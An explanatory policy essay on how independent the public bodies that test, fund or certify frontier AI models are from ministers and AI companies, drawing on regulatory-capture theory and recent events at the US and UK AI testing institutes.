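# Independence of Public Bodies That Fund or Certify Frontier AI Safety Work

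## What are these bodies, and what would it mean for them to be independent?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of companies build nearly all of them. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to study how these models could cause serious harm, to test them, and in some cases to police the companies that make them. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, an early survey by the Brussels think tank CFG, compared six such bodies. Each had a parent organisation, such as a ministry, a standards agency or a research institute.

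Such a body needs money and a mandate from its government, and models and information from AI companies. Either side may prefer some findings to others. A minister who has promised growth from AI may not welcome bad news about a new model, and neither will the company about to sell it. The body is independent to the extent that it can reach its own conclusions and act on them despite those preferences.

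### Four different jobs

The terms "AI safety institute" and "AI regulator" each cover several kinds of work. This section distinguishes four jobs because each is exposed to pressure in a different way.

Some of these bodies fund safety research by choosing questions and paying outside researchers to work on them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this through its grants. At the foot of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a government ministry.

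Testing means running experiments on a model to learn what it can do and how it fails. UK AISI also does this, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release, according to a government spokesperson in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. A test produces findings about a model but doesn't permit or forbid its sale.

Certification goes further. An authorised body states formally that a product, a firm or a process meets a set standard, so somebody must first write the standard and somebody must decide who may issue certificates. Accreditation is that second decision: the official approval of the certifier itself, as competent and impartial. People often swap the two words, and a real case helps. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess biometric AI systems under the EU's AI Act, for instance software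 that identifies people at a distance. The council vouches for DEKRA, and DEKRA can then vouch for a manufacturer's product. (Frontier models are outside this particular accreditation.)

Enforcing rules means compelling a company to do something or punishing it for not doing so. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

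Certificates matter more when a rule makes companies seek them, but lawmakers do not always create both that rule and a body to approve the certifiers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the American laws. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems, but developers do not have to hire one. They do have some reason to volunteer, since an audit can help reduce their legal liability for AI harms (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Illinois will require its large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028, but its statute names no authority to approve the auditors, who must simply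 be "competent" and "financially independent".

### Independent of whom?

The word "independent" means little until one says from whom. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010), a political science chapter, covers independence from elected politicians and from the regulated firms. To be independent of either, a body needs preferences of its own and the freedom to turn them into decisions. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) applies the same idea to a safety body for AI in policing. Such a body would have to be independent of the vendors, the police organisations that buy from them, and a government that has staked its reputation on the productivity gains.

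*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from developers or from the organisations that supply their computing power, data and funding. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and keep the work going over time. A tester that may publish whatever it likes, but runs on computing credits that the provider can withdraw next month, does not meet this definition.

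Protecting a public body from either the government or the companies it oversees can make it more dependent on the other. Funding is the clearest example. Gilardi's index of how independent regulators are on paper includes whether their budget comes from the government or from other sources, such as fees on the regulated firms. Fees are harder for a finance minister to cut, but an agency funded this way may come to depend on the companies it regulates.

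The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, discusses both dangers in *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which uses a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries. If general taxation funds a regulator, the government can influence it by cutting its budget. If fees fund it, a badly set fee can leave it short of money or captured, which means steered towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. The OECD thinks the source of the money matters less than how the regulator's needs are assessed, its funding granted and its spending controlled. That view is based on regulators of energy, water, transport, communications and payments, and may not apply to an industry in which a few firms would provide all the funding.

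The ministry and the firms are sometimes on the same side. In February 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a narrower focus for the ministry's AI institute and a new agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI to help the economy grow. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either was given in exchange for the other. Still, a ministry that hopes AI companies will help the economy grow could pass a company's wishes on to the testers without the company speaking to them. The OECD survey describes the same route in older industries, where firms put pressure on ministers and members of parliament to try to influence the regulator.

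### Five levers

How does either side actually steer a body? Most of the ways come down to five levers.

Of these, appointment and removal affects individuals most directly. Gilardi's index covers how long the head's term runs, whether a single minister makes the appointment, whether anyone can dismiss the head, and whether the term is renewable. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. The OECD puts particular weight on nomination, when the list of candidates is drawn up, and recommends independent panels for it. Companies rarely appoint public officials, but they may well hire them later.

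A public body's independence depends on the timing and size of its funding as well as the source. A government has more chances to apply pressure when it approves the budget every year than when the budget runs for several years. Size matters even if nobody makes a threat. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV.

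A body's instructions and remit determine what it may examine. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He also said, in the ministry's press release, that the institute's work would not change. Perhaps it did not, but one minister was able to change the stated limits of that work in a speech.

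Companies can also influence what a body finds by shaping the law that sets its remit. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They think this focus lets developers set the agenda and draws attention away from more common harms. The four authors work for organisations that have a stake in AI evaluation and would gain from a wider remit, and one can share Anthropic's priorities for good reasons.

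The companies mostly control access to information and staff. Testers need access to a model to test it, but in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, according to LBC. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that there are few technical experts and that many of them own shares in frontier AI companies. Governments also have some control, through pay scales, hiring rules and security clearances. In the OECD's survey, more than half of the regulators placed no limits on the jobs their professional staff took before or after working there, which allows a "revolving door" between regulators and industry.

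Independence also depends on who controls publication. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked UK AISI to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His request favoured openness, but a prime minister can also ask a body not to publish, and companies can write limits on publication into the agreements under which they grant access.

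National audit offices, which check how governments spend public money, use much the same list. Their international organisation adopted it in 2007 as the Mexico Declaration, and the OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* reprints its eight principles. They include security of tenure for the head of the office, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide what to publish and when, and control over money and staff.

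### On paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection a body has in its written rules on appointment, removal, budget, instructions and publication. Actual independence is how free its decisions are in practice from pressure by ministers or firms. Anyone can assess formal independence by reading the statute, but assessing actual independence takes more investigation. Gilardi and Maggetti list some of the things to look for, such as how often officials meet politicians and company representatives, how many staff move between them, whether appointments follow party lines, and who influences the budget.

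A body's independence in law and in practice can differ in either direction. Ministers may leave a body with weak legal protection alone because its reputation makes interference politically risky. A body can also lose a statutory right in practice without anyone repealing it. In a survey cited by the OECD, only 44% of 166 national audit offices reported timely, free and unconstrained access to the information their duties required, down from 70% that reported full access in 2017.

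According to Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, the usual case for independent agencies assumes that formal independence produces actual independence, that actual independence changes decisions, and that those changes improve outcomes. A reformer who rewrites a statute directly controls only formal independence.

### Legal forms

The *Public Bodies Handbook* from the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, sensibly bases the choice of form on how much freedom from ministers a body needs to do its work. The table below runs from the least separate form to private ones. The British terms follow the government's guidance *Public bodies*, and the entries give usual arrangements, though particular laws depart from them.

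| Form and example | Appointment and removal | Money | Instructions and remit | Information and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry (UK AISI) | Minister or senior officials | Ministry's budget | Minister, at any time | Companies, by agreement, unless a law compels them; government hiring rules | Ministry |
| Executive agency (UK Met Office) | Ministry | Ministry, sometimes with charges for services | Minister sets the framework; officials run daily work | Civil servants; whatever legal powers the ministry has | Mostly the ministry |
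| Statutory body at arm's length (UK Environment Agency) | Minister appoints the board, usually for fixed terms | Ministry's grant, sometimes with fees or a levy | Statute, plus a strategic framework from the minister | Own staff; powers in the statute | The body, within the statute |
| Multi-member commission (US Securities and Exchange Commission) | President, with the Senate's consent, for staggered terms; the law governs removal | Legislature, sometimes offset by fees | Statute; members decide by vote | Own staff; legal power to demand documents | The commission |
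| Self-regulatory organisation (FINRA, for US stockbrokers) | A board that includes industry members | Fees from member firms | Its own rules, which a public regulator must approve | Own staff; members must cooperate | The organisation, under the regulator's eye |
| Accredited private certifier (DEKRA) | Its owners | Fees from the clients it assesses | Published standards and the accreditor; the client picks the job | Own staff; the client, under contract | The contract, plus any legal duty |

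Britain also has a halfway form, the non-ministerial department, which is a government department without its own minister. Ofgem, the energy regulator, is one. SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning in September 2026, would be closest to the self-regulatory row.

The minister has less control over appointments and instructions further down the table, and in the last two rows company money replaces public money. Companies hold the models, so a body in any row needs their consent to test them unless it has a legal power to demand access. The EU's AI Office has such powers, even though it is in the top row because it is part of the Commission, the EU's executive. A government can give a body power over companies without making it independent of politicians, or the reverse.

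*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, checking was costly, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The paper therefore recommends giving the most sensitive model tests to public bodies and leaving much of the checking of company governance and security to private firms under public oversight. It did not measure whether the audits in the nine regimes worked.

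The main reason to separate these bodies from ministers and companies is that a minister faces the next election and a company the next release, while the harm from a bad decision may arrive after both have moved on. A body whose mandate outlasts them can keep to a rule when breaking it would be convenient, and others can plan on its doing so. Governments opening up their utilities used independent regulators for this reason, to reassure private investors. The main objection is that nobody elected the body. Gilardi and Maggetti observe that the spread of such agencies puts more and more of people's lives under institutions that elected officials do not directly control, and Burnham said in November 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". A common reply is to have elected politicians decide which risks are acceptable and the independent body judge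 whether a given model stays within them. Kalkar and colleagues make roughly this division for private verifiers, who in their view should not decide which risks call for regulation. The division is hard to maintain for frontier AI, because judging how dangerous a model is on thin evidence comes close to deciding whether the public should live with that danger.

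## Why is independence harder when a few powerful firms make up the industry?

Economists and political scientists have long studied how industries pressure the public bodies that oversee them, mostly in railways, airlines, trucking and utilities. Much of their theory depends on how much a firm can gain from an official decision and how many firms share the gain. Frontier AI is unusual in both respects. A delayed launch can cost a company a lot, and three companies (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) were enough to start planning a standards authority for the whole frontier AI industry.

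### Small groups with large stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explains when people who share an interest will act on it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) summarises his argument: the smaller the group, the more each member has at stake, and so the more reason each has to act. Large groups also suffer from free riding. Everybody benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so most people leave the paying to others.

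Suppose a weaker safety rule would save AI companies $400 million a year and cost the public $800 million in extra harm. If four companies share the saving, each gets $100 million and would willingly spend $5 million on lobbying, even alone. Spread across 200 million adults, the harm is $4 each, which is too little to justify the time it takes to read the rule. If 4,000 companies share the saving instead, each gets $100,000 and will be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. The weaker rule is equally bad for society in both cases, but only the four companies have a strong reason to lobby for it.

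The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who bears a policy's costs as well as who benefits. An industry gets its way most easily when a policy benefits a few firms and spreads the costs thinly over everyone else. Safety testing is the opposite case, because a few companies bear the cost of delay and the benefit goes to many people who never learn that they escaped harm. Wilson thought that governments do sometimes adopt such policies, typically when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or disaster to rouse the public. But a testing body founded in a moment of alarm will spend most of its existence in quieter years, when public attention has faded and the companies still have a stake in its decisions.

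### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler gave the best-known statement of the capture theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to new competitors over cash subsidies, since a subsidy attracts new rivals who share it. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

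An elected politician has reason to go along with this because parties need votes and money, and an industry can help with both. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody else, and most voters will not notice the few dollars that each refusal saved them.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back their new competitor. The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These three factors together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. In his second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and architects, more than half of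 the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

Stigler also suggested, but only as a plausible conjecture, that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation, and he thought the very smallest industries were mostly shut out of politics. Small firms could do better in politics than in the market. When the US government shared out the right to import oil, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. The AI frontier has hardly any small firms to claim such a share, so the industry's aims are close to those of its few large companies.

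People now treat Stigler's article as the founding text on regulatory capture, though it never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Even a friendly retrospective in ProMarket, a publication on economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), put Stigler's argument into mathematical form and reached a less one-sided conclusion. The more a politician gives to one group, the more opposition this provokes and the harder that opposition is to quiet. A sensible politician therefore stops before the industry has everything it wants, roughly where another favour would lose as much support as it gains. On this view, how far ministers protect AI companies from the government's own testers depends a good deal on how much voters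 care about the risks at the time.

According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later qualified Stigler further by accepting that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. His examples are drug approval and the American bank rules of 2010, which both carry high fixed costs that established firms can absorb but small ones may not be able to. Mandatory testing of frontier models could work the same way, so evidence that large AI companies do well under a rule would not by itself show that the rule fails the public.

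### A firm, a supervisor and a principal

Stigler and Peltzman explain why politicians might favour an industry, but they say less about what happens inside the agency. Laffont and Tirole built their theory around an agency official who has found something and must decide whether to report it.

It has three parties. The firm knows the truth about itself. The supervisor, an agency, has the time and skill to investigate the firm. The principal, Congress in the paper, sets the rules but depends on the supervisor for information.

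In the original model, the firm is a monopoly whose costs may be high or low. If the agency proves that they are low, Congress can pay the firm less, and the firm loses its excess profit. The agency may also investigate and find nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency cannot forge proof, so its only power is to hide proof and claim to have found nothing.

The same reasoning works if the hidden fact is that an AI model is dangerous. Call the firm's gain from silence *D*. The firm would spend anything up to *D* to get it, but some value is lost on the way to the supervisor. Bribery can end in prison, a promised job is years away, and a favour may offend an official's sense of public duty. Suppose that each dollar the firm spends is worth only *k* dollars to the supervisor, where *k* is a fraction between 0 and 1. Then the most that the firm can offer is worth *kD*, and the supervisor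 will report the evidence only if

value of honesty to the supervisor ≥ *kD*.

"Value of honesty" covers whatever the supervisor would lose by hiding the evidence, such as pay, reputation, promotion or a clear conscience. (Laffont and Tirole write *k* as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost of passing on a dollar's worth of value. If the firm must spend $10 to deliver $1, λ is 9 and *k* is 0.1.)

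The figures in this example are invented. A new AI model will earn its maker $300 million in profit in the first month after release. A public testing body with a budget of $100 million a year finds evidence that would delay the release by a month, and the company cannot recover the lost profit later. *D* is then $300 million, or three years of the testing body's budget. If *k* is 0.1, *kD* is $30 million.

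Honesty is unlikely to be worth $30 million to any one official in money terms. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody discovers the suppressed result, discovery would have to cost the official more than $150 million to outweigh a $30 million offer. In practice, nobody is likely to offer that much, and many officials would refuse any sum. The $30 million is the most that the official's silence could be worth to the company.

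Suppose instead that 100 companies split the same monthly profit equally. Each company's *D* would be $3 million, and the most it could offer would be worth $300,000 to the official. Concentration matters here because it means much more money depends on a single finding.

Concentration matters in two other ways. Some of what a firm spends on influencing its supervisor is lost along the way, partly to the cost of getting organised, which Laffont and Tirole expect to be small for a firm and large for scattered consumers. They also compare a firm the government needs with one it can do without. If the government is ready to shut down a high-cost producer, a low-cost firm gains nothing by posing as one and has no reason to influence the agency. A government could block one of a hundred frontier AI suppliers without much trouble, but ministers may hesitate when there are only four or five, particularly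 if their own departments use the model in question.

Laffont and Tirole list several things a firm can offer an agency besides bribes, which they did not think were common. These include future jobs, friendly relationships and freedom from public criticism. A firm can also help elected politicians who have influence over the agency.

### How to make honesty the better bargain

The inequality suggests several remedies. The government can raise the value of honesty, reduce *k*, or take away the supervisor's choice to stay silent.

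In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress pays the agency more when it produces evidence. It is hard to imagine a testing team receiving a $30 million bonus, and paying testers for alarming results would give them a reason to find them. This problem doesn't arise in the theory because evidence cannot be forged, but a judgement that an AI model is dangerous often depends on how the tester interprets ambiguous results.

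Reputation is a more practical reward. Tirole (1993) argues in *The Internal Organization of Government* that governments rarely tie pay closely to results because much of officials' work is hard to measure, and that officials work largely to advance their careers. Career prospects can motivate them only if the people who might promote or hire them can see what they did. Testers can gain standing among other researchers by publishing difficult findings under their own names, but not if their reports stay secret.

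Laws against bribery, limits on gifts and public records of meetings all reduce *k*. If they cut it from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example, the most the company could offer would fall from $30 million to $3 million. But companies can change their methods. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer the revolving door to a bribe, because hiring a former regulator publicly signals that the firm rewards leniency. Rules for testers also don't affect what a company offers to the ministers above them.

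The government could instead require every test result to go automatically to parliament or a second public body. Even a second tester with the same evidence would help, because the company would have to silence both. The $30 million would have to be split between them, so honesty would need to be worth only $15 million to each, or $3 million each with ten testers.

Tirole sees the same logic behind much ordinary bureaucracy. Governments make officials follow fixed rules because they do not trust them to judge fairly when other people's money is at stake. Government buyers, for instance, often have to put price ahead of quality because outsiders can check price more easily. This wastes the official's knowledge. A fixed pass mark for AI models would make it hard for a company to get favourable treatment, but a tester who noticed a new kind of danger might be unable to act on it. Companies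 would also have more reason to influence the choice of tests, which happens before there is any result to hide.

Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce *D*, which Congress does in their setting with contracts that leave the firm less profit to protect. For frontier AI, a government could test models well before the planned launch, while the company still has time to fix problems. If that cut the delay in the example from a month to a week, *D* would fall to about $70 million and *kD* to $7 million. This looks like the most promising remedy for frontier AI because officials would not have to resist such a large temptation, though companies would have to hand over their models early.

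All of this assumes that the principal wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public faithfully, which they admit is an oversimplification. A minister may also prefer silence, in which case nobody is left to reward honesty.

Their result that pressures from different groups do not necessarily cancel out makes this more worrying. Suppose Congress would order a polluting factory to produce more if it knew the factory's costs were low. The owner wants to hide the low costs to protect profits, and environmentalists want to hide them to limit production. The two groups have opposite aims, but both gain if the agency does not report the costs. A company that wants to launch a model and a ministry that wants investment have even more in common. In the theory, groups that want the evidence published have no such influence, because the agency's power lies in hiding information.

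### What AI companies have been doing

The most detailed study of these pressures in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is now nearly three years old. It draws on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time. These were the most common answers.

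| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion towards certain problems, measures and kinds of rule | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what governments learn about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Gain from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
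| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel of influence in only four interviews. The more common answers were mostly about ideas and information. A testing body is also open to this kind of influence, because it has to decide which dangers to look for and the companies know most about their own models. One interviewee said that companies like to have their fights "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Others described academics who relied on companies for the computing power to study large models.

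Most of the experts interviewed worried that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler expected established firms to seek strict rules that would keep out newcomers. Only three of the experts discussed the use of rules against competitors. One said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. That cost also helps to explain why the frontier has so few firms, because it keeps most others out even without regulation.

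The counts reflect what a particular group of experts noticed and do not measure how well any channel worked. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Handing people a list of channels may also have prompted some of the answers. No such AI rules were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviewees could say little about how companies treat an agency with power over them. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

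Lobbying records can help check such impressions, though they measure effort rather than success. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. One interviewee reported that companies accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered in 2023.

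Since then the companies and their investors have moved heavily into elections. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million and campaigns for light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's starting fund was roughly ten times the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre. The winners of these elections set the budgets and powers of government testers.

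### How much of this is capture?

These sums alone do not show that AI companies have captured their overseers or soon will. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn against diagnosing capture too quickly. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Olney was only predicting what the commission would do.

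Carpenter and Moss set three tests for a claim of capture. The person making it should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, comes closest in American history to meeting this high standard, and they have doubts about the proof even there.

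On the public evidence, DSIT's decision to narrow its AI institute's focus, which it announced alongside the agreement with Anthropic, would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Someone could argue that the narrower focus served the public badly, but nothing published shows that Anthropic asked for it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. That is a serious limitation for frontier AI, where companies and governments negotiate over testing largely in private. It is also a reason to build in safeguards before anyone has proved capture, since a plausible danger is enough to justify a safeguard.

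Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry has made regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be without any. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation. They suspect weak capture is common. A testing body that softens some of its reports could still catch dangers that nobody else would, so closing it would be a poor remedy.

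Rivalry between the companies may also protect the testers' independence. If a public body goes easy on one developer, the others have a reason to complain and the expertise to explain what the testers missed. The election spending shows that the industry is divided on regulation, and some AI companies have lobbied for a stronger US testing centre. Tirole argues more generally that governments can learn a lot from advocates who compete to make opposing cases. But companies that attack each other over a particular model may all want tests that are cheap, quick and confidential. They have little competitive reason to oppose a weakness that benefits them all, and a few firms can agree on a common position more easily than many can.

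Other industries could be a stronger counterweight. Stigler found that veterinarians, whose main customers were livestock farmers, got licensing laws later in states with more livestock. He reasoned that customers with a large stake can organise against a profession that wants protection. Banks, hospitals and insurers could play a similar part in AI, because a dangerous or unreliable model could cost them a lot of money. They have more at stake than an ordinary voter and more money to spend on it. But they would mainly worry about failures that hurt their own business, and might care less about a risk that falls mostly on other people.

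A small industry may also be easier to watch. A parliamentary committee could question the head of every frontier company in a single day, and journalists can follow each major launch, whereas a public body that oversees thousands of firms has to work from samples. But having few firms makes comparison harder. Tirole notes that looking at Ford helps one judge the managers of General Motors. A tester with only four or five developers to compare may struggle to tell whether a problem comes from an unusually careless developer or from a difficult technology. A certifier with so few possible clients also depends heavily on keeping each one. Close public attention works best on what outsiders can see. Journalists will notice that a company released its model on time, but they will not know what the testers found the week before unless somebody tells them.

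## What has happened to the US and UK government institutes that test frontier AI?

For a while, government testers published their findings. In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later they published one of OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested both models before deployment, according to the AI Security Institute's list of its own work.

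The two institutes looked much alike at the time. Each was a new unit inside a government ministry, with no statute of its own and no power to compel companies to do anything. Two years later, the British institute was briefing the prime minister and still publishing research, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped issuing public reports. The law can't explain much of this difference, because hardly any law applied specifically to either institute.

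### The American centre up to July 2026

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The safety institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Kelly had also chaired the international network of such institutes, and the head of the British institute became chair in July 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

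Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test unreleased models from the main American developers and publish some of its assessments. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI.

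The serious trouble began in April 2026. The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis that argues for a stronger centre. Several news organisations agree that Burns lasted only days. The reason is less certain. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised this. A June Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports only that some officials felt the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic.

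If the reported reason is correct, the White House objected to a connection with one particular company and had no general rule about ties to the industry. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led alignment research at OpenAI and was still in post in July. There is still a reasonable case against letting someone move straight from a frontier company to running the body that tests its models.

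In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about agreements for the centre to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It gave no explanation. The removal was visible to the public, but the claim that White House officials ordered it comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story.

The public reports stopped in June. The same unnamed people told the newspaper that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had instructed the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her on-the-record reply, saying that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was working closely together.

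Later events make it well established that the centre stopped publishing its reports. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Only the account of who ordered the halt, and why, depends on anonymous sources.

The centre kept testing models in private, but its results seem to have had little influence. In June the Commerce Department temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier, and its director had reportedly briefed officials. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which the evaluations mattered little. Part of this account also relies on unnamed sources. It points to a weakness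 that the usual lists of safeguards can miss, which is that a testing body may reach its own conclusions without anyone in government being obliged to consider them.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, so the administration had no obvious reason to distrust him. Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head while keeping that post.

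### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Its source was an unnamed White House official, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month Burns arrived and left.

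The Associated Press followed with a story on 8 November, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline describes staff as already reporting to the White House, but the article describes only the request. Neither news story cites a written order, but the two rely on different kinds of sources and describe similar arrangements, so some arrangement of this kind was likely under way. How much control it gave the White House over test results is unknown.

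Observers of the centre disagree sharply about the change. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise technical judgements, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter brings executive discretion and secrecy, and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

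Others thought that a centre nearer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The White House official who spoke to The Information argued on practical grounds that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its decisions on AI. The export-control episode makes this plausible, because a testing body at NIST, several layers below the cabinet, had apparently been unable to influence the decision with its evidence.

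A real promotion should bring visible changes, such as a permanent director, a bigger budget or a return to publishing. None of these had appeared when the Associated Press published its story, but that was only about a month after the first report of the move, so their absence is weak evidence for politicisation.

That October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, took their concerns about AI safety to the White House. They wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump had put in charge of coordinating AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists no addressee at the Commerce Department.

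### Why OpenAI wanted a stronger tester

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was the most prominent company to defend it. In June OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the centre's testing to reporters. According to unnamed people in the Hindustan Times story, companies including OpenAI had also talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power.

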